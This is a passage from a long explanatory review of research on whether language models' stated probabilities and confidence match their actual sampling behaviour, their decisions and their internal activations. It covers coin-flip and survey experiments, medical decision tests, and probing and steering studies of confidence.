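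When a reply contained several answers, the first still followed the step, but the second compensated for it. At 49%, the first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". With ten answers per reply, Gemini's average share of ones was close to $p$.

These answers still weren't independent draws, because their totals varied too little. If each of ten answers has a 15% chance of being "1", about 18% of replies should contain three or more ones. Of the five models tested, Qwen 3 wrote no ones in 98.8% of its replies. Replies from the other four clustered heavily around exactly one "1", roughly describing a 15% chance rather than sampling from it.

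### The fair coin

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random coin flip 200 times at temperature 1, and it answered "heads" 85% of the time. In a separate test, the prompt gave the target distribution as 50% for each side, but one side came up in 97.5% of the replies. When they asked GPT-4o to write out the probabilities instead, it gave essentially 50% for each.

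They measured the errors with the total variation distance:

$$TV(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

Total variation distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common. With two options, it is the difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to either option. In the second test, GPT-4o's tosses were 0.475 from the target, while its written distribution was 0.02 from the target. The 0.02 gap probably came from the measurement, because a program drew 200 tosses from the written distribution before comparing it with the target, and 200 draws from an exact 50/50 distribution typically give a distance of about 0.03.

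The 50% is the coin's chance of landing heads and the 85% is the model's chance of writing "heads", so both can be accurate. But the prompt asked for a random toss, so a model that writes "heads" 85% of the time fails the task. To do the task, the model only has to give "heads" and "tails" equal probability. It doesn't need its own source of randomness, because the program that samples the tokens provides it.

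Jang and colleagues repeated the 50/50 test with five newer or larger models. The table gives the share of tosses that landed on the more frequent side, first with one toss per reply and then in lists of 20 tosses.

| Model | One toss per reply | Lists of 20 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.5% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 55% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77% | 50% |
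| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.5% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5% | 50% |

The size of the failure depends on the model, and Gemini 3 Flash came close to a fair coin's 50/50 split. Across five targets, including uneven ones such as 70/30, the frequencies from single draws by the five added models were more than 0.20 from the target in 21 of 25 cases. The frequencies in the lists were never more than 0.05 from the target.

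Results were similar when models chose among more options. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 in all 200 calls. GPT-5.4's answers varied much more. It gave 59 different numbers, and the most common, 73, came up only 11% of the time.

Raising the temperature can't fix most of these cases. When told to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o gave A an output-layer score 14.75 higher than B's. At temperature $T$, this makes A $e^{14.75/T}$ times as likely as B. Lowering that ratio to 7/3 would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's limit is 2.

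Reasoning didn't help much either. In one version, the prompt told GPT-4o to pick a number between 0 and 1 and to answer A if the number was below 0.7. The numbers it picked ranged from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. The model followed the procedure correctly, but the procedure required random numbers, and the ones it picked weren't random.

GPT-4o wrote the 20 tosses in almost the same order in all ten lists, and it alternated between heads and tails more regularly than a real coin does. As in the experiments of Yang and Zhang, the lists were therefore not really samples. When the researchers asked for a list of only one toss, the model did as badly as it had without lists.

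### How post-training changes sampling

Jang and colleagues also compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. The average distance from the five targets rose from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5-7B. The pretrained models weren't reliable samplers either. Their prompts also included three worked examples that the post-trained models' prompts lacked, which could explain some of the difference.

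A second experiment kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model's weights, or parameters. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the weights before post-training and $\tau$ for the change that post-training made, one can build intermediate models with weights

$$\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\tau$$

and also go past the released model by setting $\alpha$ above 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance was 0.198 at $\alpha=0$, 0.459 at $\alpha=1$ and 0.519 at $\alpha=1.25$. This is good evidence that post-training itself made sampling worse. Simply training for longer didn't have this effect, since a version of Qwen2.5 with further pretraining on code scored 0.168, slightly better than the original.

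OLMo-2, whose developers released every stage of the model, got worse with each kind of post-training. The distance grew from 0.236 to 0.321 after training on example answers, to 0.411 after training on human preferences, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Because each stage builds on the one before, these figures don't show what any stage would do alone.

Lovering and colleagues also found that the output of chat models had less entropy than that of their pretrained versions, by 0.50 bits on average for the marbles. That comparison is rougher because the pretrained models gave the two colours only 30% to 54% of the total probability.

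In these tasks, post-training made the models' outputs more concentrated, whereas one would expect flatter outputs if it made models hedge everywhere. The distributions the models wrote stayed close to their targets, whether or not the targets were even. So these models can write 50/50 where it is correct without defaulting to it.

### Two readings of the gap

There are two possible explanations for the gap between the probabilities a model states and the frequencies in its samples. The model may be repeating a figure that is common in its training text, such as "50%" for a fair coin, without using it for anything else. Or the stated probability may describe the world, while the samples reflect the model's output habits, such as a preference for "heads" or for 42 when picking a random number. If the second explanation is right, the mismatch isn't evidence against the stated probability.

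The coin experiments can't distinguish between these readings, because the prompt either gives the probabilities or makes them obvious. A program that copied "70%" from its instructions would describe the target perfectly. Tasks in which the model has to work out the distribution itself provide better evidence.

Yang and Zhang tested models on a problem from genetics. A short piece of genetic sequence, called a read, matches two genes equally well. So far, 1,000 other reads have matched only gene A and 1,500 only gene B. The prompt asks the model to assign the new read so that the final counts reflect the real activity of the genes, which means choosing A 40% of the time. All five models derived the 40% figure from the counts in their reasoning, but then chose B almost every time.

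A betting game gave a less clear result. Its payoffs make it best to choose heads 40% of the time, and the models could again work out this strategy but did not follow it. But against an opponent who plays well, heads and tails have the same expected payoff in a single round, so a model that always picks tails loses nothing in that round, although an opponent who knew its habit could exploit it.

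Opinion surveys are a stronger test, because the prompt contains neither the answer nor the numbers needed to calculate it. Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with a five-point answer scale. For the sampling method, GPT-4o answered every question as 100 invented people, each described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. For the description, it wrote the distribution of public answers in a single reply. The average distance from the real survey results was 0.46 for the pooled answers and 0.22 for the written distributions.

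Using invented people didn't cause the poor result. When the researchers copied these six attributes from people who had actually answered each question, the distance was 0.484, no better than before. A more likely cause was the lack of variation in the answers. In a test with 100 pairs of person and question, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repeated calls for 57 pairs. A real person would also be fairly consistent, but the many people who share any one combination of six attributes don't all have the same opinions.

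The model's errors in describing the survey answers were essentially uncorrelated with its errors in sampling them (0.008). If sampling failed only because the model lacked knowledge, it should have sampled badly on the same questions it described badly. Even on the 25 questions with the worst descriptions, the description was closer to the survey than the samples were, with an error of 0.339 against 0.494. These results are evidence that the descriptions reflect some knowledge of public opinion. The evidence would be more convincing if Jang and colleagues had included a comparison with an even split, because an even split can score well on opinion questions without any such knowledge, as it did on the surveys used by Kambhatla and colleagues.

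Another experiment suggests that the descriptions and the samples draw on some of the same information. The researchers varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description from call to call. This reduced the distance between GPT-4o's answers and the survey results from 0.46 to 0.36. For Qwen3-8B, it also reduced the distance between the pooled answers and the distribution the model had written, from 0.507 to 0.291. Spreading answers at random would have a similar effect if the written distribution was broad, but the pooled answers were closer to that distribution than to an even split, which was 0.360 away. Changing only the spacing and punctuation had almost no effect for GPT-4o.

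### Completions that favour the wrong outcome

The second reading works best when samples merely exaggerate the likelier option. It works less well when a model favours an option that is less likely by its own stated figures, as Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) observed in *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*. They gave ten open models about 1,300 problems on dice, coins, arbitrary choices and medical statistics. Each problem appeared both as a multiple-choice question about a probability and as a text that stopped just before the outcome, which let the researchers read the token probability of each possible ending.

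In one problem, 18% of the healthcare workers at a hospital are on surgical wards. The prompt gives the rates of three conditions in each group and includes a question about Sam, who works somewhere in the hospital.

| Condition | Surgical wards | Other wards | Sam's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 8% | 16% | 14.6% |
| Anxiety | 13% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Depression | 7% | 5% | 5.4% |

The last column is the weighted average, so for burnout it is 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16%. When asked how likely Sam is to have anxiety, Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct option, "11%". When completing a sentence naming the condition Sam is most likely to have, it assigned 99.08% to "anxiety". In the explanation that followed, it calculated 14.56% for burnout and 10.54% for anxiety, but still concluded that anxiety was more likely.

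The difference between a coin and a tossed coin can't explain this, because the sentence makes a false claim about Sam. The written numbers were more accurate than the conclusion next to them. However, the comparison exaggerates the model's skill with explicit questions. An average of 13% and 10% has to lie between them, and 11% was the only option that did, so the model could have chosen it without any calculation. By contrast, to complete the sentence correctly, the model had to compare the averages for different conditions.

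In the dice problems, Llama-3.3-70B gave the six faces of a fair die nearly equal probabilities when the text described a single roll. But when the text first mentioned the result of an earlier roll, the probabilities for the next roll shifted toward or away from that result, even though the rolls were independent.

Arbitrary choices are particularly relevant to the claim that models default to uniform distributions. Mondal and colleagues told models that all the options, labelled with letters, were equally likely. With two options, the models' token probability for "A" was between 72% and 99%. With six, it was between 24% and 79%, when the correct figure is 17%. When asked directly in a multiple-choice question, the models answered that the options were equally likely. They stated a flat distribution because it was correct here, even though their token probabilities weren't flat.

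A researcher using one of the simpler bridge principles that Keeling and Street discuss would conclude from these token probabilities that the model believes A is more likely. The model's multiple-choice answer contradicts that. Neither output is obviously the model's real opinion, but the token probability includes an order effect unrelated to the options themselves.

### Summaries of a model's own answers

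All these tests compare a statement with facts about the world. To find out whether a statement describes the model itself, a researcher can ask the model to summarise the answers it might give, then compare the summary with answers sampled from it. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) developed a score for this comparison, SelfReflect, in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*.

In their example, a model asked "What is the main city of France?" might usually answer Paris but sometimes Marseille or Toulouse. A faithful summary of its answers would mention all three and make clear that Paris is the most likely. It wouldn't add a city that never appears in the samples, even one with a good claim to being the main city.

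Comparing a piece of text with a distribution over texts is difficult, so the score uses a fill-in-the-blank test:

1. The researchers sample 50 answers from the model at temperature 1 and obtain the summary they want to test.
2. They sample another 50 answers and hide one word at a time, leaving out very common words such as "the".
3. A second model, the judge, predicts the hidden word twice. The first time it sees the summary, and the second time it sees the first 50 answers instead.
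4. They measure the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities and average it over all the hidden words, answers and questions.

In symbols, with $q$ for the question, $s$ for the summary, $a_{1:50}$ for the first 50 answers, $b_i$ for the hidden word and $b_{-i}$ for the rest of the new answer, the score is the average of

$$W\big(p_J(b_i\mid q,s,b_{-i}),\;p_J(b_i\mid q,a_{1:50},b_{-i})\big)$$

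where $p_J$ is the judge's distribution over possible words and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, another name for the earth mover's distance that Kambhatla and colleagues used. A lower score is better. If the summary says only "Paris", the judge will hardly ever predict "Marseille" for a hidden city, but after reading the 50 answers it will sometimes do so. The difference raises the score. A good summary gives the judge the same information as the samples and leads to the same predictions.

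Kirchhof and colleagues checked the score on summaries whose quality they already knew. Good summaries scored higher than ones with altered facts in 99.8% of cases, and higher than accurate ones with missing details in 94.2%. A language model asked to rate the summaries directly put the good summary above the one with missing details in only 47.9% of cases. The score was less sensitive to the weights given to the answers. Summaries with percentages scored higher than plain lists joined by "or" in 83.5% of cases, and summaries with verbal expressions of uncertainty did so in 74.4%.

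Models mostly failed the test when they had to summarise their answers without help. *SelfReflect*, the 2026 conference version of the work, reports that neither reasoning nor fine-tuning enabled them to say what they were uncertain about. They could write faithful summaries when the researchers first sampled several answers and put them into the prompt. The models could therefore describe a distribution in words, but had difficulty describing their own without seeing samples from it.

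It is hard to treat a model's stated uncertainty as a measure of how its answers are distributed, but a statement that matches those answers poorly can still be informative. If GPT-4o writes that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and its own tosses are heads 85% of the time, the statement describes the coin accurately but not the model's tosses. It would be useful to ask the same model for both the coin's chance of heads and the share of runs in which it would itself write "heads". A model that can tell the two questions apart should answer 50% to the first and about 85% to the second.

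### Probabilities and decisions

If a model's stated probability is empty, it should also have little to do with what the model chooses. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* with medical diagnosis, using patient data on heart disease and diabetes, and simulated cases of fever and crying in children based on an expert's probabilities. They asked each model how likely a patient was to have the condition and, in a separate conversation, whether it would diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and each saw 200 cases five times per task.

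A sensible choice depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on the probability. A doctor might treat a patient with only a 20% chance of a dangerous infection. Since nobody knows how much weight a model gives to each mistake, Yamin and colleagues looked for patterns that would be inconsistent with the stated probabilities under any weighting.

Their main test checks whether the stated probability reflects all the information that the model uses to tell ill patients from healthy ones when it makes a decision. Suppose a model states 40% for each of 100 patients, and 40 of them turn out to be ill. The stated figure is the same for all 100, so it can't distinguish the ill patients from the healthy ones. If the model's decisions depend only on that figure, it should diagnose the condition about as often in the ill patients as in the healthy ones. If it diagnoses the ill ones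 more often, its decisions must depend on information that the 40% leaves out.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure how serious the failures were, the researchers trained a program to predict each decision from the stated probability, then added the patient's true condition as an input. The table shows how much the added input reduced the program's prediction error.

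| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 16.4% | 14.8% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.2% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.5% | 0.9% | 22.8% | −2.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 3.0% | 0.6% | 8.4% | 12.3% |

In four of the 16 cases, the true condition improved the predictions by less than 1% or made them worse, so the stated probability left out little that mattered. In the others the improvement was larger, up to 22.8% for DeepSeek R1 on fever. Some of this improvement might come from details that affect the decision for other reasons, such as age, if the model tends to treat infants more cautiously. With those details added to the program's inputs, the improvements were mostly smaller but remained statistically significant in 12 of the 16 cases.

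An honest report can fail this test if it is rounded or noisy. For example, a model might estimate 45% for some patients and 55% for others, write 50% for all of them, and diagnose the condition whenever its estimate is above 50%. Its decisions would follow its estimates perfectly, but among the patients marked 50%, those it diagnosed would be ill more often than those it didn't. Such rounding is plausible, given how often models write multiples of five. The reports were also noisy, with an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points when the researchers repeated the same question.

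The second test checks whether a model becomes more likely to choose "yes" over "no", or at least not less likely, as its stated probability rises. There were no significant reversals in 15 of the 16 cases, and the exception was Llama 4 Scout on diabetes. Reversals were more common when the choice involved declining to decide, but GPT-5 with high reasoning had none on any task. These results are only weak evidence that the probabilities and the decisions have a common basis, because a stated number with no relation to the decision would also produce few significant reversals.

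Yamin and colleagues also changed the stated purpose of the question by telling the models how their probabilities would be scored. For both versions of GPT-5 and for DeepSeek R1, this changed the answers about as much as repeating the same question did. Llama 4 Scout's answers typically shifted by about 22 points, more than twice as much as they varied between repeats, so its stated probabilities depend partly on the wording of the request. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning changed every model's answers more than repeating the question did.

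The models whose decisions best fitted their stated probabilities weren't consistently better at keeping those probabilities coherent with each other. The researchers tested this coherence by asking for the chance of illness before and after revealing a further fact about the patient, and for the chance of each possible value of that fact. The first figure should equal the average of the later ones, weighted by the chance of each value. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of a simple statistical program trained on the real frequencies.

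These tests can show that a stated probability isn't the full basis for a decision, but they can't show that it is. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent that wrote random probabilities and made random diagnoses would pass the main test. They conclude that stated probabilities can still help people understand a model's behaviour if checked for the particular model and task. Averaging several stated probabilities for each patient before running the main test would help separate noise from information that the model uses to decide but leaves out of its stated probability.

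## Measurements and interventions inside the model

With open models, researchers can record the activations that lead to a stated probability. They can also alter those activations while keeping the text the same, to see whether the stated probability changes.

### Probes, steering and patching

A language model processes text in layers. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to those numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and MLP blocks (small networks within each layer) transform the information at a single position. A token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it.

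The simplest kind of probe is linear. From the list of activations $h$ at one position, it computes

$$\hat y = w\cdot h+b$$

and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $\hat y$ matches known values, such as whether the model's answer was right. A probe that works on new questions shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Cacioli reports that probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to useless. He calls this a readout failure, meaning that the signal exists but doesn't reach the written number. Another possibility is that the probe, which learned from the correct answers, combines scraps of information that no later layer combines.

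Steering changes the activations while the model runs. The researcher adds a direction $v$ with strength $\alpha$:

$$\tilde h = h+\alpha v$$

Usually $v$ is the difference between the average activations in two groups of replies, such as confident and unconfident ones. If stated confidence rises and falls with $\alpha$, then $v$ affects the output. This doesn't show that $v$ represents an assessment of the answer, because a direction that only made large numbers more likely would have the same effect.

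Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. If copying the original run's activations at one position brings back the original reply, that position holds enough information to produce it. Ablation removes the contribution of a position or component, often by substituting an average over many questions. If the reply changes, it depended on that contribution. If it doesn't change, other parts of the network may hold the same information. Averaging activations from confident and unconfident replies doesn't produce medium confidence, so the average isn't a neutral substitute.

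### An assessment stored next to the answer

A model might work out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or it might assess the answer earlier and retrieve the result when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt showed a TriviaQA question with the answer Gemma had given earlier, then asked for one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). They focused on the line break just after the answer and the colon just before the label. The line break comes before the request for a rating, so any confidence signal there must have formed before the request.

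The steering direction was the average activations for 25 "Almost certain" replies minus those for 25 "No chance" replies. All the replies were to questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so the direction doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the line break raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered confidence. This effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the colon worked best later, at layers 30 to 35, which would fit with the model storing an assessment at the line break and retrieving it at the colon. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect.

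In the patching experiment, the researchers took answers with high stated confidence and replaced the answer's tokens with averages, so that Gemma no longer had access to the answer. Its stated confidence fell to the lowest label. If Gemma defaulted to fifty-fifty, its confidence would have moved to the middle of the scale, though a garbled answer also justifies a low rating. Restoring the original activations at the line break in a single layer brought back part of the lost confidence.

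Copying the line break's activations from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. These shifts went beyond the disruption from swaps between questions with similar confidence, so the line break carries information about confidence that transfers between questions, not only the content of the answer.

The researchers also cut connections between positions, using a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Cutting the colon's direct connection to the question and answer changed the digit in about 10% of cases, no more than cutting a control connection did. Cutting its connection to the line break changed the digit in up to about 21% of cases. This supports the idea that the model retrieves information from the line break, but the digit usually stayed the same, so the information probably has other routes to the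 colon. With the longer prompt that listed the ten labels, cutting the connection to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between.

Stated confidence reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. In another analysis, activations at the same position explained about 75% on their own. The estimates probably differ because the researchers tuned the probe differently, so the exact share is uncertain.

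Despite the extra information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. Some of what the line break adds may therefore be unrelated to whether the answer is right, such as a tendency to rate certain topics highly.

The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues shows that the assessment forms before the request in the rating prompt. They also conclude that it forms automatically while the model generates its answer. The experiment comes close to showing this, but Gemma was reading an earlier answer, not writing a new one. The activations would be the same in both cases only if the preceding text were identical, and it wasn't, because the prompt that produced the answers had put the rating instructions first.

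The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Ablating the line break had no effect in Magistral, possibly because information about confidence was spread across its written reasoning.

### Confidence and declining to answer

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a Google DeepMind study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal confidence also affects its choice to answer a question or abstain. They gave each model 1,000 factual questions with four answer options. They first made the model choose an answer, and recorded both the token probability of its choice and its stated confidence on the same ten labels. They then asked the questions again with a fifth option to abstain.

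In the first round, GPT-4o had to answer every question and was right 63.7% of the time. In the second, it could abstain, and it did so on 56.6% of the questions and was right on 69.1% of the rest. Token probability from the first round, corrected for calibration, was the best predictor of abstention in the second. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty, the information available on Wikipedia or the question's wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. The prompt encouraged this caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

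Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B), even after the researchers accounted for token probability and difficulty. It was a worse guide to correctness than token probability, and the correlation between the two measures was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Stated probabilities therefore contain some information about a model's decisions that token probabilities lack. This is compatible with the medical experiments of Yamin and colleagues, in which decisions drew on information missing from the stated probabilities, because stated probabilities and decisions can share some information without sharing all of it.

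The researchers then steered Gemma on 500 questions. Its abstention rate was 28.2% without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. The steering direction came from comparing questions where the best answer had a much higher token probability than the abstention option (option 5) with questions where the gap was small. It may therefore partly represent a tendency to choose or avoid that option, rather than confidence alone.

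Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect came from a shift of token probability from abstention to the real answers. This explains little about the mechanism, because Gemma always picked the most probable option, so a large enough shift in those probabilities is a change in its choice.

The questions that steering made Gemma abstain from also don't seem to have been much harder for it than the ones it answered. As the share of questions answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, accuracy on the answered questions fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%.

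Probes gave similar results. Just before Gemma chose an option, its activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in the corrected token probability. Each measure seems to reflect only part of the information about confidence in the activations. But the activations did not predict correctness any better than the token probabilities did. A probe trained on them for that purpose had an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below the token probabilities' 0.62.

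In the TriviaQA experiment, by contrast, the position just before the answer held little information about stated confidence, and steering there did not change it. The question format may explain the difference, since a model has already processed every multiple-choice option by that point but has no answer to an open question to assess until it writes one. In the abstention study, activations at the end of the question, before the options, also held almost no information about confidence.

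### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Some smaller models seem to represent their chances of success separately from the confidence they state. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. In one prompt, they asked the model to solve a problem. In another, they asked it only to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could solve the problem.

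Miao and Ungar measured accuracy as the share of 50 attempts that succeeded. In the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B, a probe for this accuracy explained up to 55% of its variance on new questions, and a probe for stated confidence explained up to 85%. They compared the weights of the two probes, $u$ and $w$, using the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,w)=\frac{u\cdot w}{|u|\,|w|}$$

The cosine between the directions was below 0.04 at every layer, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains information about its accuracy but fails to use it when stating a number.

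A low cosine is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. The quantities along two such directions can also rise and fall together, just as height and weight are correlated although they have separate columns in a table. Miao and Ungar partly address the problem by comparing sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was 76 to 80 degrees, about the same as between random sets. This comparison still doesn't show whether the two predictions agree from question to question.

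The finding that the confidence and accuracy directions are nearly orthogonal depends partly on the method used to find them. When the researchers instead subtracted the average activations of low-confidence replies from those of high-confidence ones, and did the same for accuracy, the cosine between the two directions reached 0.26, which is a weak alignment.

With a third prompt, which asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" because they think solving the problem interferes with the confidence signal. But this prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal, though the request for a solution may have.

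They also used steering to change the ratings. They built the steering direction by adding notes to the prompt that asked for different levels of confidence, then comparing high and low ratings for the same question. On mathematics problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence was about 65%, and steering could lower it to 23% or raise it to 99%. Directions from mathematics problems also worked on other subjects, and directions from pretrained models worked in their post-trained versions. Because the directions came from instructions to report more or less confidence, these results show that researchers can control the stated number, but they don't show that the model normally bases it on an assessment of its answer.

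Steering every question by the same amount can't make the ratings more informative, so Miao and Ungar chose a separate steering strength for each question. They used the accuracy probe to predict the model's chance of success, then applied the strength that would typically make the model state that number as its confidence. The table gives the ECE in percentage points on mathematics problems.

| Model | Before steering | After steering | Reduction |
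|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4 times |

The paper summarises the improvement as four- to sevenfold, although its figures give a wider range. The result confirms that activations contain useful information about accuracy before the model begins its solution. But the researchers connected that information to the stated number themselves, and they could have shown users the probe's estimate without having the model write it.

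### Components that raise the number

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make it state high confidence in wrong answers. Two post-trained models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answered questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers measured the preference for high confidence as the average output-layer score for a set of high numbers minus the average for a set of low ones.

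They then replaced the model's wrong answer with the true one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. For the main analysis, they kept only the cases in which this sharply lowered the preference for high numbers. They compared the two runs to estimate how much each connection between components contributed to the difference. In Qwen, about 3,000 of the 527,743 connections were enough to reproduce most of the difference, and removing them cut the preference for high numbers by 75% to 79%.

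The components that mattered most were in the middle and later layers. In Qwen they were mainly MLP blocks, and eight of the top ten components for one set of factual questions were also in the top ten for the other two question sets. The researchers either replaced the activations of each model's top ten components with an average or steered them away from overconfidence. The table shows the results for Llama on PopQA, a set of factual questions.

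| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering, strength 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Replacement with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

Changing ten components removed nearly all of the calibration error, so these components clearly affect the stated number. But raising the strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.063 to its best value, 0.020, while making the Brier score worse. The answers were the same, so the stated numbers had almost certainly become less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that wrote nearly the same low number every time could produce this pattern. The paper gives no AUROC that would settle this.

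The gains were smaller on MMLU, where the best steering reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.281 to 0.188. Platt scaling, which adjusts only the written numbers, had a lower ECE in all four comparisons, including 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. Its better calibration is consistent with the claim that these components raise stated confidence.

Another experiment tested whether the components respond to the truth of an answer. Qwen had said that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect. For questions like this one, the researchers replaced the model's answer with one of four alternatives and measured how much its preference for high numbers fell.

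| Replacement | Example | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | 8.50 |
| Same meaning as the true answer | political leader | 8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | 7.71 |
| Unrelated answer | board game | 8.68 |

The drops were about equally large, and the analysis identified mostly the same components each time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components make the model confident in any answer it has already given, largely regardless of whether the answer is true.

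But stated confidence would also fall when the true answer replaced the model's own if the model were faithfully reporting a mistaken assessment. If Qwen's internal state strongly favours "architect", both "politician" and "priest" should receive lower confidence. The result for "board game" is harder to explain this way, since a detailed assessment should rate an absurd answer below a plausible one. The "board game" result is therefore better evidence of a crude preference for the model's own answer than the result for the true answer.

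The choice of cases also limits the conclusion. The researchers had excluded wrong answers for which the truth raised the model's confidence. When they analysed those cases separately, none of the top ten components were in the original top ten. Other parts of the model may therefore help it recognise a correct answer.

### Whether both accounts can be right

In the experiments on Gemma, stated confidence draws on an assessment of the answer, but in the smaller models much of it seems to come from parts of the network that respond little to correctness. Model size may affect how much each contributes, but it doesn't explain the disagreement by itself. Kumaran and colleagues found signs of a stored assessment in Qwen 2.5 7B, while Zhao and colleagues found components that inflate confidence in the post-trained version of Qwen 2.5 7B.

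Differences between the tasks explain more of the apparent disagreement. Miao and Ungar's models rated their chance of solving a problem before they had an answer. In Gemma, the signal that affected stated confidence appeared only after the answer, so the two findings hardly conflict. Zhao and colleagues did ask for confidence after an answer, but they looked for components using only confident errors. A signal that lowers confidence in most wrong answers would be hard to find that way, because confident errors are the cases where it failed.

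Both accounts can therefore be true of the same model. Suppose its internal assessments correspond to 80% for one answer and 40% for another, but later components push both numbers up and it writes 95% and 90%. The stated numbers still put the answers in the right order, but they are too high and too close together. This would also fit the results for Llama, where moderate steering removed much of the inflation but stronger steering seems to have removed useful information too.

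This combined account goes beyond what the experiments tested. The steering directions for Gemma's ratings and those used by Miao and Ungar came from differences in stated confidence, and the abstention study's came from differences in token probability. None of the four studies steered along a direction that tracks how often the model is right on each question. The evidence that internal signals cause the stated number is stronger than the evidence that those signals track the model's errors.

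### Applying these methods to flat reports

These four studies concern confidence in a single answer, so they don't explain why a model writes 25% for each of four options. It might have no preference, or it might have one that the numbers don't reflect. To tell the difference, a researcher could train a probe on the activations from just before the model writes the distribution, to predict how often it chooses each option in repeated samples. If the probe predicted a strong favourite but the model wrote four equal numbers, the researcher could steer toward that favourite and see whether the written numbers became uneven.

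The single-answer results may not carry over to distributions, because a distribution has no one answer for the model to assess, and each number it writes can influence the next. A model can also hedge in its token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues describe earlier work by Stolfo and colleagues, who found neurons in the last MLP block that spread out these probabilities and so limit the penalty for confident mistakes. When a model writes its confidence, such neurons could make it less certain to choose "90" over "70" without necessarily moving the number it writes toward 50.

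## Training experiments: what changes when models are rewarded for accurate probabilities

Probing and steering experiments suggest that a model's activations contain information about its accuracy that its stated probabilities often lack. Training is another way to test this. If training a model to state accurate probabilities on trivia questions also makes its probabilities separate right from wrong answers in medicine and mathematics, the model probably already had the information and learned to express it. If the probabilities improve only on trivia, the model may have learned something new, such as which kinds of trivia question it tends to get wrong.

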